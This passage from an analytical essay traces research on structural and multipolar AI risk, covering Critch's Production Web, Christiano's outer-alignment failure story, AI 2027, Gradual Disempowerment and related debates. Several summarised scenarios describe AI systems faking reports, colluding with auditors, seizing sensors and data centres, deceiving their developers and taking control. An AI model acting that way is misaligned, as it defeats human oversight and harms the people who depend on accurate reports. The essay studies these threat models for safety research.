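The rest of Critch's case assumes that alignment goes well. He expected that once companies could build powerful AI that reliably served an individual customer, economic and political pressure would make them sell it. Many people and organisations would then have such systems, a change he called the "alignment revolution". Society would become much harder to understand, and events would move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms would have to hold other algorithms accountable. In a research agenda earlier in 2020, he and a co-author had put forward the idea that many people and many AI systems will soon be involved in delegating tasks, and this argument applies it to the choice of research topics.

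A local takeoff would undermine the step about selling, because one project could keep its system and use it to pull ahead. Critch admitted that he might be wrong about wide distribution and welcomed research on the other possibility. His argument therefore depends on takeoff not being local, but not on its speed or continuity.

He explained his worry in terms of how research fields grow. After hearing a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng in 2011, he came to believe that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work. By 2020 he expected alignment to grow quickly too, and to create a need for research that most alignment researchers thought premature. He had formed these views mostly during the two years he spent on his research agenda, and in 2018 had considered writing about a social contract for algorithms. The timing matches the turn to gradual takeoff,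 but his stated reason fits the common-cause account better.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

The ranking came without concrete stories of extinction. Critch (2021) supplied them in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch used the term *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, for what the stories had in common, a process among many agents that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps.

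Critch's example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group goes. Critch pointed out that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave it. He thought some dangers from AI might be similar, so that aligning or shutting down one company's system would be harder, and less useful, than changing the rules for all the companies.

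Critch argued that a robust process probably has a *control loop* that keeps it going, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature. In a market, a firm that produces more slowly than its competitors loses business to them, so production speeds up again even if that firm never does. Someone who identifies the loop can predict where the process is heading without knowing who will take each step. Critch thought Zwetsloot and Dafoe had a fairly similar perspective but had paid little attention to the loops.

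He did not consider all such processes bad. He endorsed, for example, a market in which private regulators compete to offer ways of controlling AI, since competition might help regulation keep up with the technology. He also recommended studying organisations that run dangerous equipment with very few accidents, because their habits and checks keep working when the staff changes.

### The Production Web

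The main story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several technology companies use it to build software that analyses a firm's finances and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all their work. Firms that keep their human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry.

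The most automated firms in construction, materials and utilities then begin to trade mainly with one another. With robots that can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside firms. One of these firms builds software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the human workers, who receive generous payments.

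People are pleased at first, because goods are very cheap. The firms switch to digital currencies when banks become too slow for them, and governments lose the records they would need to audit the firms. Regulators also struggle to bring a case under competition law, which mainly covers harm to consumers. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely keep it satisfied. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the web for basic needs and cannot stop it. It gradually uses up or destroys things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

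Critch then retold the story with a different beginning, in which the first product helps engineers write code. Engineering jobs therefore disappear before management jobs, and one of the automated firms later builds the management software. In a third version, banks automate themselves instead of losing their customers, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract automated firms, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow them or lose influence. All three versions end in extinction, and in all three, pressure to produce more and faster rewards automation, whatever order it comes in.

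Critch chose the endings himself, so the three versions illustrate robustness but cannot prove it. They show that the order of automation need not matter if competition is strong enough to overcome every attempt to slow down. One reader doubted that competition is that strong, because large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to automation. A test would have to measure how quickly firms that refuse to automate fall behind their competitors, and whether regulation can compensate them.

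### Fast versions of the same failure

Critch intended his argument to apply to fast takeoffs too. In his "flash war", two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to destroy the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In one version the machines retaliate automatically, and in another, human officers believe the false alarm and follow their orders to retaliate. A more accurate detector would help in both cases, but so would ending the policy of answering threats with threats.

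The fast economic story lasts little more than a year. A company releases software that lets anyone create a *decentralized autonomous organization* (DAO), a program that makes deals and takes a share of the profits. Dozens exist by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and during the first year they build free houses and run news sites that reinforce people's good opinion of DAOs. In the second year, three DAOs cover the Earth with factories that build factories, each producing five more a day until it runs out of materials. At that rate, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week if none ran out of materials. The three DAOs agree to divide the planet and the space above it instead of fighting, and humanity dies out for the same reasons as before.

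Critch asked readers not to concentrate on how fast the technology takes off, and wrote that processes of this kind can arise at any speed. He included fast stories partly because machines make more of the decisions in them, so computer scientists can describe them more precisely and then ask what changes if slower humans take over some of the steps. He still thought speed mattered somewhat, since a slow war gives people more chances to make peace.

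This is strong evidence against the claim that people had to accept gradual progress before they could take structural risk seriously. It is weaker evidence against a claim about locality, because all of Critch's stories have several powerful actors. He divided takeoffs by speed and number of actors, and deliberately left the two unipolar cases out of his post.

In the comments, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century through two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology, and no more than about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. He added that both figures had fallen considerably over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments had begun to press for regulation. If his concern had shifted from a single winner to competition, the first figure should have risen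 while the second fell.

### Two groups that hardly overlapped

Critch complained that there was little overlap between the people who thought in technical terms about existential risk from AI and those who did so about agent-agnostic processes. The second group was large and growing, because many AI researchers study how groups of learning systems form alliances or exhaust a shared resource, but few of them were concerned about extinction. Among people who did worry about extinction, most of the attention to such processes came from the humanities and social sciences. He named a 2020 paper on cooperative AI by Dafoe and several DeepMind researchers as an important exception.

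This was three years after the essays by Christiano and Grace. The takeoff explanation allows for some delay, since researchers need time to learn a new field. But alignment researchers had argued about takeoff more than almost anyone, so if a change of view about it redirected anyone's work, it should have redirected theirs early. Instead, social scientists wrote about structural risk within a year or so of the essays, and most technical researchers had yet to follow. Critch predicted that for at least another three to five years, researchers concerned with existential risk would continue to neglect multi/multi delegation, in which several people hand tasks to several AI systems.

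He also listed earlier work that he regarded as successes. Four items date from before 2018:

- Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race
- Alexander's essay on Moloch
- Alexander's ascended economy, which resembles the Production Web
- Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), on how societies get stuck with bad arrangements

The later items on the list include Dafoe's research agenda, the article by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and an essay in which Grace argued that a bad future could involve both misuse and misalignment. Neither of the February 2018 essays on takeoff is included. One commenter thought the list showed that the AI safety community deserved more credit than Critch had given it. Critch agreed to soften his wording and said he mainly wanted more communication between the two groups.

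### Would aligned companies starve their shareholders?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the failures in these stories seemed to be ordinary misalignment, because the management programs and DAOs did not serve their owners' goals. Christiano pressed this objection at length, arguing that competition explains why firms produce a lot but not why nobody benefits from what they produce. A company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate, trade within the web and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would eventually spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If food and oxygen were running out, its AI should work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories, and it could explain the problem to the board while there was still time.

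Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and that very small defects add up. If each of *n* decisions is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are safe is

p^n

At *p* = 0.9999 and *n* = 1,000,000, the probability that every operation is safe is practically zero. Critch had calculated in his 2020 post that being 55% sure of a million safe operations requires being about 99.99994% sure of each. The formula is a good guide if a single failure could kill everyone. It suits the Production Web less well, because the damage there builds up over years and people could correct many of the early mistakes.

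Critch then described how an aligned system might do harm. At first, an automated chief executive meets its board regularly so the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, and its competitors have stopped holding them. The directors tell the system to act without checking with them, even though it may warn them that its decisions will then serve them less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree. Critch called this a bargaining failure. He thought an additional careful researcher would do more good by working on such bargains than on alignment, because the largest technology companies already had every reason to make their systems obey them.

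Christiano replied that a system which keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while leading them towards their deaths is a central example of misalignment. He agreed that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining. But he thought the cost of looking after humans was too small for competition to eliminate. By his estimate, if everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one person reinvests 95%, that person's share of the world falls by only about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, the person keeps

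10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of the original share, so the loss is only about a third. Christiano accepted that war or insecure property rights could do much more damage.

Critch suggested another mechanism, in which two cultures both want to preserve human values, but part of one culture cares only about efficiency. That part makes its culture more productive, so the other culture invests in something similar to keep up. Groups that share one simple aim may also cooperate better than groups with complicated human values, an idea Critch took from Wei Dai, so the two efficient parts could work together and overwhelm both cultures. Christiano asked for an example. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its discoveries to Chinese competitors would earn less, so selection should favour firms that sell their discoveries, which is also what their country would want. Critch did not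 give an example that satisfied him, and planned a new post to clear up the confusion.

Shulman doubted that governments would stand by. He argued that the United States, its allies and China made up a large part of the world economy, were few enough to bargain, and had avoided nuclear war. He also expected honest AI advisers to warn leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was about to die. He granted that the great powers might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought reasonably good alignment between each system and its user would remove most of the danger. Another commenter proposed a version of the flash war in which mostly aligned systems sincerely give bad military advice because they are poor at bargaining. Shulman thought AI powerful enough to be given such authority should be able to forecast the risk.

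Christiano made the stronger argument about the Production Web as Critch first wrote it, since its companies pursue opaque goals left over from training, and Critch was willing to call them misaligned. But competition still explains why people keep using such companies after they have begun to worry. In his newsletter, Shah judged that the story would no longer be plausible if either the misalignment or the failure to coordinate were removed. He thought technical researchers would probably do slightly more good by working on alignment, though each person's interests mattered more.

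The exchange fits poorly with the idea that the turn to gradual takeoff led to work on structural risk, because Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, was the main critic of shifting technical effort towards interactions among many AI systems. Both men expected many actors, but they disagreed about how costly alignment would be and whether technical research could improve coordination. Either position is compatible with any view of takeoff.

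### A world that looks good on camera

A week after Critch's post, Christiano (2021) published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier. It describes a boom in which AI runs factories, designs weapons and chooses investments. People soon stop understanding the details and judge the systems by results, such as whether profits rise and whether cities stay safe in war games.

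Early failures are easy to see. An AI adviser puts its client's money into a fraudulent scheme, and a factory conspires with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Developers respond by penalising any result that later turns out to be false and adding cameras, satellites and more audits. These measures work for years. When drones that steal and kidnap become a threat, for instance, new rules make every attack traceable to somebody who has to pay for it.

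But the systems have learned to prevent reports of trouble, and for a long time the easiest way to do that is to prevent the trouble itself. Eventually machines build and maintain all the sensors, and the only way people can check one AI's account of a factory is to ask another AI. The systems then seize the sensors and data centres, replace the incoming data with reports that everything is perfect, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

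Christiano's story has a structural element, since a country that switches off its machines becomes militarily irrelevant unless its rivals do the same. But when a commenter asked where the misalignment was, Christiano answered that every machine in the story was misaligned. His alternative to Critch's account included competition and widespread dependence on AI, but the fault was still in each system's goals.

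He also gave speed more weight than Critch did. He centred the story on a world that goes from "kind of weird" to explosive technological change in about three years, though he thought it might take up to 30. He wrote that a much faster takeoff would make the story much scarier, and that a much slower one would make it significantly less scary, mostly because people would have more time to solve the problems. On this view, gradual progress makes such a failure possible but also gives people a better chance of preventing it.

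### Had readers already changed their minds?

Critch's stories of slow failure might have found a readier audience because people had stopped expecting one AI to take over suddenly. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) provides the best evidence. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran the survey in August 2020, before either of Critch's posts, and published the results in June 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied.

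Earlier surveys had mostly asked broader groups of experts how likely an AI catastrophe was. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports answers of around 20% from people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI and around 7% from ordinary technical researchers in one survey from 2012 to 2014. The 2020 survey asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

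- a single hostile AI quickly gains enough power to take over the world, which the survey called "Superintelligence"
- many AI systems seek influence and then fail catastrophically, as in the second part of *What failure looks like*
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, as in its first part
- developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans
- somebody deliberately misuses AI
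- something else happens

The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios and 20% for "something else". The means were between 15% and 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "something else". Respondents disagreed widely. Each scenario was given 70% or more by at least one respondent, while 89% of respondents gave two or more scenarios a chance of 10% or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a total of 50%, so misalignment was still a prominent concern but far from the only one.

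The most relevant figure for the takeoff explanation is that 69% had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that these people had not necessarily come to doubt a fast takeoff and might have decided that some other disaster would probably happen first. A researcher who had once heard of only one scenario would lower its probability after learning of five more, and they noted that nearly all the others had become prominent only in the previous four years. So the new scenarios about many actors may have caused the decline in belief in a single takeover, rather than resulted from it.

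Still, by the time Critch published, many readers were less attached to the older scenario, which may have made them more receptive. One commenter on his post reasoned as people would have to for the takeoff explanation to be right. The commenter wrote that a slower takeoff makes every kind of failure less likely but helps much more against a single runaway system, so failures involving many systems would be the main danger if takeoff were slow enough.

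Another reader, who had made everyone they mentored in alignment study the post, gave a simpler reason for its success. The reader thought Drexler had already had the central insight, that disaster does not require one agent to take over, but that people had ignored his report because it was unreadable. Critch thought readers who found the Production Web easy to imagine probably did so because its market forces seemed realistic. Neither explanation involves anyone changing their mind about takeoff.

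### Seven stories sorted by speed and number of actors

By September 2021 there were enough stories for Sam Clarke, one of the survey's authors, and Sammy Martin to classify them. They asked whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or several take over, and what kind of misalignment is involved. The first two questions sort the seven stories like this:

| | One system takes over | Several systems take over |
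|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in capability | The classic "brain in a box" | Critch's fast economy of DAOs |
| No sudden jump | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff with a decisive strategic advantage | Both parts of *What failure looks like*; Christiano's 2021 story; the Production Web |

Clarke and Martin left out the flash war because they covered only takeovers, in which AI systems with undesirable goals end up making the most important decisions. Like Christiano, they treated the Production Web as a case of misalignment. They considered its systems' goals further from human wishes than those of the systems in his 2021 story, because the Production Web's systems do not try to win human approval. They also thought competition would have to be unusually intense for people to keep deploying dangerous AI after a series of smaller accidents.

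In the table, every story without a sudden jump dates from 2019 or later, which is the order the takeoff explanation predicts. But Alexander's ascended economy would belong beside the Production Web, and he described it in 2016 while expecting a sudden takeoff.

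## After 2021: faster takeoff expected, structural work continues

From 2023 on, several prominent forecasts described AI speeding up its own development so much that takeoff would last only a few years. If belief in gradual takeoff had kept structural work going, that work should have weakened as these forecasts spread, except for work on arms races, which a faster takeoff makes more urgent. The forecasts are an imperfect test, though, because they mostly described a faster takeoff without returning to the earlier idea of a sudden jump.

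### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, built an economic model of takeoff. It measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate all of them. Reaching either point requires AI that is good enough at the tasks and enough computing power to replace everyone who does them now. Firms must also be able to switch profitably within a year if they make it a priority. Automating the first 20% would be worth about $10 trillion a year, because world output is roughly $100 trillion and about half of that pays for labour.

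Davidson measured progress in *effective compute*:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

An algorithm that needs half as much computing power for the same result therefore counts as a doubling. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as AI able to do a fifth of them, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. The length of takeoff is roughly this distance divided by the average speed of progress. His estimate changed a good deal as he added detail:

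| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with people doing all the research | about 8 |
| The same with more bottlenecks | about 12 |
| Adding AI's own contribution to research and growth | about 5 |
| Median of many simulations with varied inputs | about 3 |

AI shortens takeoff in this model because it does part of the research on algorithms and chips, and because a richer economy can spend more on training. Davidson then used his own judgment to adjust the result for jumps and delays the model leaves out. His median was still three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years.

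Progress in the model is continuous and very fast. The median gap in Davidson's simulations was about 2,000-fold, so effective compute doubles eleven times in three years, or about once every three months. A project six months behind the leader would have a little over a quarter of the leader's effective compute. Davidson expected the next stage to be even faster, with superintelligence less than a year after AI could do all cognitive work. AI that could do all cognitive work would multiply the research effort on algorithms more than tenfold, and algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year. If ten times the effort brought ten times the speed, they would double about every five weeks, and a project with a six-month lead would have algorithms 32 times as efficient. Diminishing returns might make that advantage much smaller.

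Davidson assumed that capabilities improve smoothly with research effort, so his model can't show whether takeoff will be continuous. He also ignored the delay between developing AI and putting it to use, so the 20% milestone describes what AI could do in the economy, which may be well ahead of what firms have done with it. If adoption is slow, the world might look fairly ordinary until close to the end, much as Yudkowsky had argued in 2021. Three years may also be too short for the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano had used to define slow takeoff.

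### Two countries and a fast takeoff

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario that combines a fast takeoff with a race between the United States and China. A fictional American company uses its own AI systems to do AI research. Each generation speeds up work on the next, and less than a year separates the first superhuman programmer from superintelligence. A Chinese competitor steals one of the models and stays a few months behind. When staff at the American company find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them, a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing to China, and the American and Chinese systems later make a deal and wipe out humanity. In the other, the company goes back to systems that people can monitor, and a small group of officials and executives ends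 up with enormous power.

The pressure on the committee is structural, since a more cautious company would not change what China wants. It resembles the pressure in the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model where every team knows how capable the others are and the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. But the two endings differ because of one decision by the committee, and a purely structural risk would not depend so heavily on a single choice. The system that kills everyone is also misaligned in the ordinary sense. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the scenario both as a conventional story of sudden takeover and as an account of conflict between America and China.

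Kokotajlo and Alexander could both write about a fast takeoff without giving up their interest in competition. Kokotajlo had been asking since at least 2019 who would win if progress was gradual, and Alexander had described multipolar traps in 2014 while expecting one AI to escape them.

Some academic work from 2025 also described AI improving itself. Jedlička discussed a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves until they reach a hypothetical technological singularity. Ishizaki and Sugiyama assumed that only limited resources would hinder this process. Jedlička thought such unhindered progress highly unlikely because society can respond to technology as it develops.

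### Harm without anyone in charge

Structural work continued during the same years, often with the same people doing it. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) argued that most research papers on existential and other society-wide risks from AI still focused on the misalignment of a single advanced system. In 2019, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, had himself modeled humanity's relationship with its machines as one human and one machine. He and Critch now called this view too narrow, because serious harm can come from many systems interacting or from people misusing systems that do what they are told.

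Critch and Russell sorted risks by asking who is accountable. If no company, army or other unified group is mainly responsible for the technology, a risk belongs to their first type, *diffusion of responsibility*. If such a group exists, they asked in turn whether it expected the technology to have a large effect, expected harm, intended harm, and was acting for a state. These questions cover every possible case, but Critch and Russell pointed out that a taxonomy can be exhaustive without being useful, and gave the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number.

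Their real example of diffuse responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. In a fictional example, employers use an algorithm to predict whether an applicant will be arrested in the next year. The people it rejects struggle to find work, so more of them steal to meet basic needs. Police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, and each arrest raises the predicted risk for similar people. Nobody wants this result, and neither example requires superintelligence or any takeoff.

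Critch and Russell also retold the story of the Production Web, in which the harm builds up too gradually for people to act together in time. They compared the problem to traces of lead in food, which no single consumer can notice in a meal but which can damage the mental health of a whole population. This part of the paper does assume a gradual takeoff. They suggested a regulator for algorithms like the one for food and drugs. It would be useful at almost any takeoff speed, but it would probably be easier to set up if progress were slow.

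A few months earlier, David Krueger, an AI researcher who had written a research agenda with Critch in 2020, had attacked the usual division of risks on different grounds in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023). He objected that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when many people may have seen it coming and not taken it seriously enough. Several readers thought he had misunderstood the word. One said that engineers use it for obvious risks that nobody dealt with. Shah pointed out that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, and that "structural" sounds more as if nobody in particular was at fault.

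Krueger called this a good point but still worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will push them to be less careful. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, wanted a way to tell newcomers that AI might kill everyone even though nobody wanted it to. He suggested replacing "accident" with a description of what the people who ran "the AGI code" had intended. Krueger replied that this wording assumes a single piece of AGI code, which already excludes many possible risks. His objection is about responsibility and does not depend on how quickly AI improves.

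*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) gave speed a much larger role. Kyle Kilian divided structural risks into those that begin with existing social conditions, those that begin with an AI system, and harmful feedback loops between the two. An example of the first kind is a company releasing an untested model because its rivals are close behind. His feedback loops include the contest over computer chips. China removed barriers between civilian research and its army, and the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, which led to a black market and sped up China's efforts to make its own. Kilian admitted that it is hard to say what came first in such cases.

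He called the speed of capability gains the dominant factor in the tension between AI and society, because rapid change puts more strain on institutions than they can easily absorb. He therefore wanted planners to simulate everything from slow to "super-exponential" progress. He also proposed an index of structural risk that would track how far AI has spread, how deeply companies and armies have adopted it, how governments respond, and how much people depend on it. Experts would have to score several of these by judgement, so two panels might rate the same country quite differently. If he is right, a faster takeoff is a reason to do more structural work.

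### Systems that stop needing people

The work that depends most openly on gradual progress is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025). It argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated attempt by AI to seize power. Krueger was a co-author.

Kulveit and colleagues began by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve human interests as well as they do. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But the systems also need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues thought this less visible influence might matter more. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, even if it cares little about them. If AI can do what people now do, that reason disappears, and voting and consumer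 choice become weaker too.

American consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national output goes to labour. Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work. Companies that insist on close human oversight of AI will tend to lose to those that don't, and people may stop learning a skill years before machines can replace them because they expect to be replaced. The early stages could feel good. In Kulveit and colleagues' simple model, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. People might be rich but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, they might be unable to afford food or energy because automated firms would outbid them.

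The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideas have always needed people to believe them, so an ideology that destroyed its community of believers usually disappeared too. Ideas that AI systems create and pass to each other would not have that limit. Kulveit and colleagues saw a small early case in "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became part of later models' training data, and people found that a few lines of text could get other companies' models to behave the same way.

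The comparison for governments is with states that depend on oil revenue, which raise less tax from their citizens and so have less need to give them a say. AI could similarly reduce the tax that governments raise from citizens. It could also replace soldiers, police and officials, who can now refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

Kulveit and colleagues argued that these systems may not keep one another in check, because fixing one can put more strain on another. Suppose a government taxes automated companies and gives the money to people who have lost their jobs. That protects their income, but the problem of keeping the economy aligned with people's interests becomes one of keeping the state aligned with them, because they now depend on the government for income and it no longer depends on them for revenue.

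This is roughly what we would expect from work on structural risk if the takeoff explanation were right, since the whole scenario unfolds through incremental progress. But the paper argues that gradual progress is enough for a catastrophe even if there is no jump, and one can make that argument without believing that a jump is unlikely. The paper also traces the idea to Bostrom, Hanson, Alexander, Christiano and Critch, among others, and so presents itself as continuing a discussion that began well before 2018. It says that misuse and abrupt takeover by misaligned AI had motivated most work on existential risk from AI, which suggests that seven years after the turn to gradual takeoff, people who worked on structural risk still considered it a minority interest.

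Gradual loss of control need not take long, either. Kulveit and colleagues quoted Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. In 2021 he had estimated at least a 10% chance of something similar happening this century. The two estimates describe slightly different events, but his concern about structural failure seems to have grown even as he expected the whole process to be over within a couple of decades.

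### Would people resist?

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected that such scenarios show a society moving towards catastrophe with almost no opposition. He examined *Gradual Disempowerment* and an account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a crisis causes it to collapse. In his view, both rely on feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that would slow the decline. He argued that people who lose their work and influence are likely to organise, form parties, boycott products or sabotage machines, and that different countries may take very different paths.

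He added that people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was healthy before. Beliefs about AI could work the same way. Jedlička used the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superintelligence, perhaps long before anyone builds it. On this account, society could change abruptly even if technical progress is smooth, so even someone who is sure of gradual takeoff should not expect politics to change gradually.

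The criticism is partly fair. *Gradual Disempowerment* says much more about incentives than about political conflict, and it describes its scenario as one that could emerge from the natural evolution of current trends. But it does consider resistance, including regulation, taxes on AI and cultural norms against handing over too much. It argues that these measures would be hard to keep up because each gives up some of the benefits of AI, and countries that refused to adopt them might become more powerful than those that did. Jedlička would need to show that opposition could overcome this pressure in several rival countries at about the same time. Historical examples of successful resistance within one country don't quite settle that.

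Christiano's objection to the Production Web also applies here. AI that is really aligned with people should warn them that they are losing control and help them bargain. Kulveit and colleagues included something like this among their remedies, proposing AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. But they argued that aligning individual systems would not be enough, because each system could follow its instructions while society drifted away from what people want. How well such help would work depends largely on how much bargaining power people still have when they need it. Owning shares might not protect them for long. The paper cites the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution.

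Later work has tried to make gradual disempowerment easier to observe or explain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of it in how people use chatbots today, such as acting on a distorted picture of reality or on values that are not their own. It links these signs to the larger scenario through competition. Teams of humans and AI may replace people who work alone if the teams' work costs less, even if it reflects people's values less well. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a chain of causes in which public outrage makes careful deliberation look slow, governments hand more decisions to AI, people lose the ability to make such decisions, and they can then no longer challenge the results or regain control. The paper states that this requires no sudden jump in capabilities. But if each of five steps had an 80% chance of following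 from the last, the whole sequence would happen only about a third of the time.

### Continuity as a reason to study single systems

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is some of the clearest evidence against the takeoff explanation. It was the safety plan of Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI laboratories. Rohin Shah was its first author, and Dafoe, who had helped introduce the term "structural risk" six years earlier, was a co-author.

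The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps if computing power and research effort rise fairly gradually. This assumption puts no limit on how fast capabilities grow in calendar time. Shah and colleagues thought it plausible that AI would automate research, leading to more and better AI that would automate still more research in a runaway loop. They also thought that powerful AI might exist by 2030. Their view of takeoff was therefore close to Davidson's.

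They defined structural risks much as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had, adding that a change to one AI system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented the harm either. They described this as a much bigger category than misuse or misalignment but left it out of the plan, explaining that structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. They said some of their technical work might still help, because regulators could demand more of companies that know how to train AI towards goals that are hard to specify exactly.

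This plan assumes that progress will be continuous but sets structural risk aside, which suggests that belief in gradual takeoff does not by itself lead researchers to structural risk. In the plan, continuity is a reason to expect that developers can test their safety methods on today's systems, find out what goes wrong, and prepare for the next few steps without having to plan for an AI of unlimited power. That is a good reason to work on one system at a time. The decision to set structural risk aside came from a division of labour between companies and governments, and it would have made sense under most views of takeoff.

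### Many agents at work

Researchers had a more practical reason to study interactions by then, because companies had begun to use AI *agents*, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report led by Lewis Hammond, sorts the possible failures into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, where agents with different goals fight; and collusion, where agents cooperate when people would prefer them to compete. The report lists factors that make such failures more likely, including differences in the information agents have, selection pressures, and the difficulty of making commitments that others will trust. One of its case studies is about the risk that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations collude to keep prices high. That problem already exists, so taking it seriously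 doesn't depend on a view about takeoff. The report also notes that most other surveys of AI risk concentrate on individual systems.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a small version of the same kind of problem. Five agents share a server that can supply 20 units of computing power, and each requests between 2 and 8 units per round. If each requests 4, the total is 20 and they all get what they requested. But an agent does its own task better with more, so each has a reason to request 5 or 6. Once the total passes 20, the server reduces every agent's share and they all do worse. A rule for sharing the server would help much more than changing one agent.

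Such rules are harder to make when the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between agents controlled by one organisation, agents in a group with shared rules, and agents in an open environment that nobody governs. In the open environment, agents can change the marketplaces and tools that other agents rely on, and they may converge on a position none of them held at the start. Each agent is also under pressure to adopt whatever strategy works, and no agreement limits this.

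Experts disagree about how much of this is new. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that consulted 272 of them, one suspected that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents. Another thought that interactions mostly make other risks worse and are not really a separate danger. A third comment suggests that proper controls on each deployed system would deal with coordinated cyberattacks, which is close to the single-system view.

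Some of the newest structural work is about organisations and has little to do with how AI develops. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind three earlier technological disasters. Normalization of deviance is the way people get used to small departures from safe practice when nothing goes wrong. The paper argues that a company can complete every test and review its safety policy requires and still drift towards failure, because the same habits affect how its staff carry out the tests. This claim doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. The paper also argues that warnings about AI have focused almost exclusively on the danger of powerful systems, a complaint similar to one Critch made in 2021. People who study a neglected subject have an obvious reason to stress its neglect, but they have now done so through several changes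 in opinion about takeoff.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) takes a more cautious view of competition. Competitors may each behave reasonably and still produce a less safe result for all of them, but legal liability, coordination or customers' demand for reliable products can change that. The paper treats competitive pressure mainly as working through other causes of harm, and asks for evidence of its effect in each setting.

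## Other causes, and what counts of publications show

Research on structural risk almost certainly grew between 2016 and 2021, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Three surveys of the literature cover most of that period, and none has a category for structural work. They are still useful for judging how quickly the whole field expanded and, to some extent, who wrote about what.

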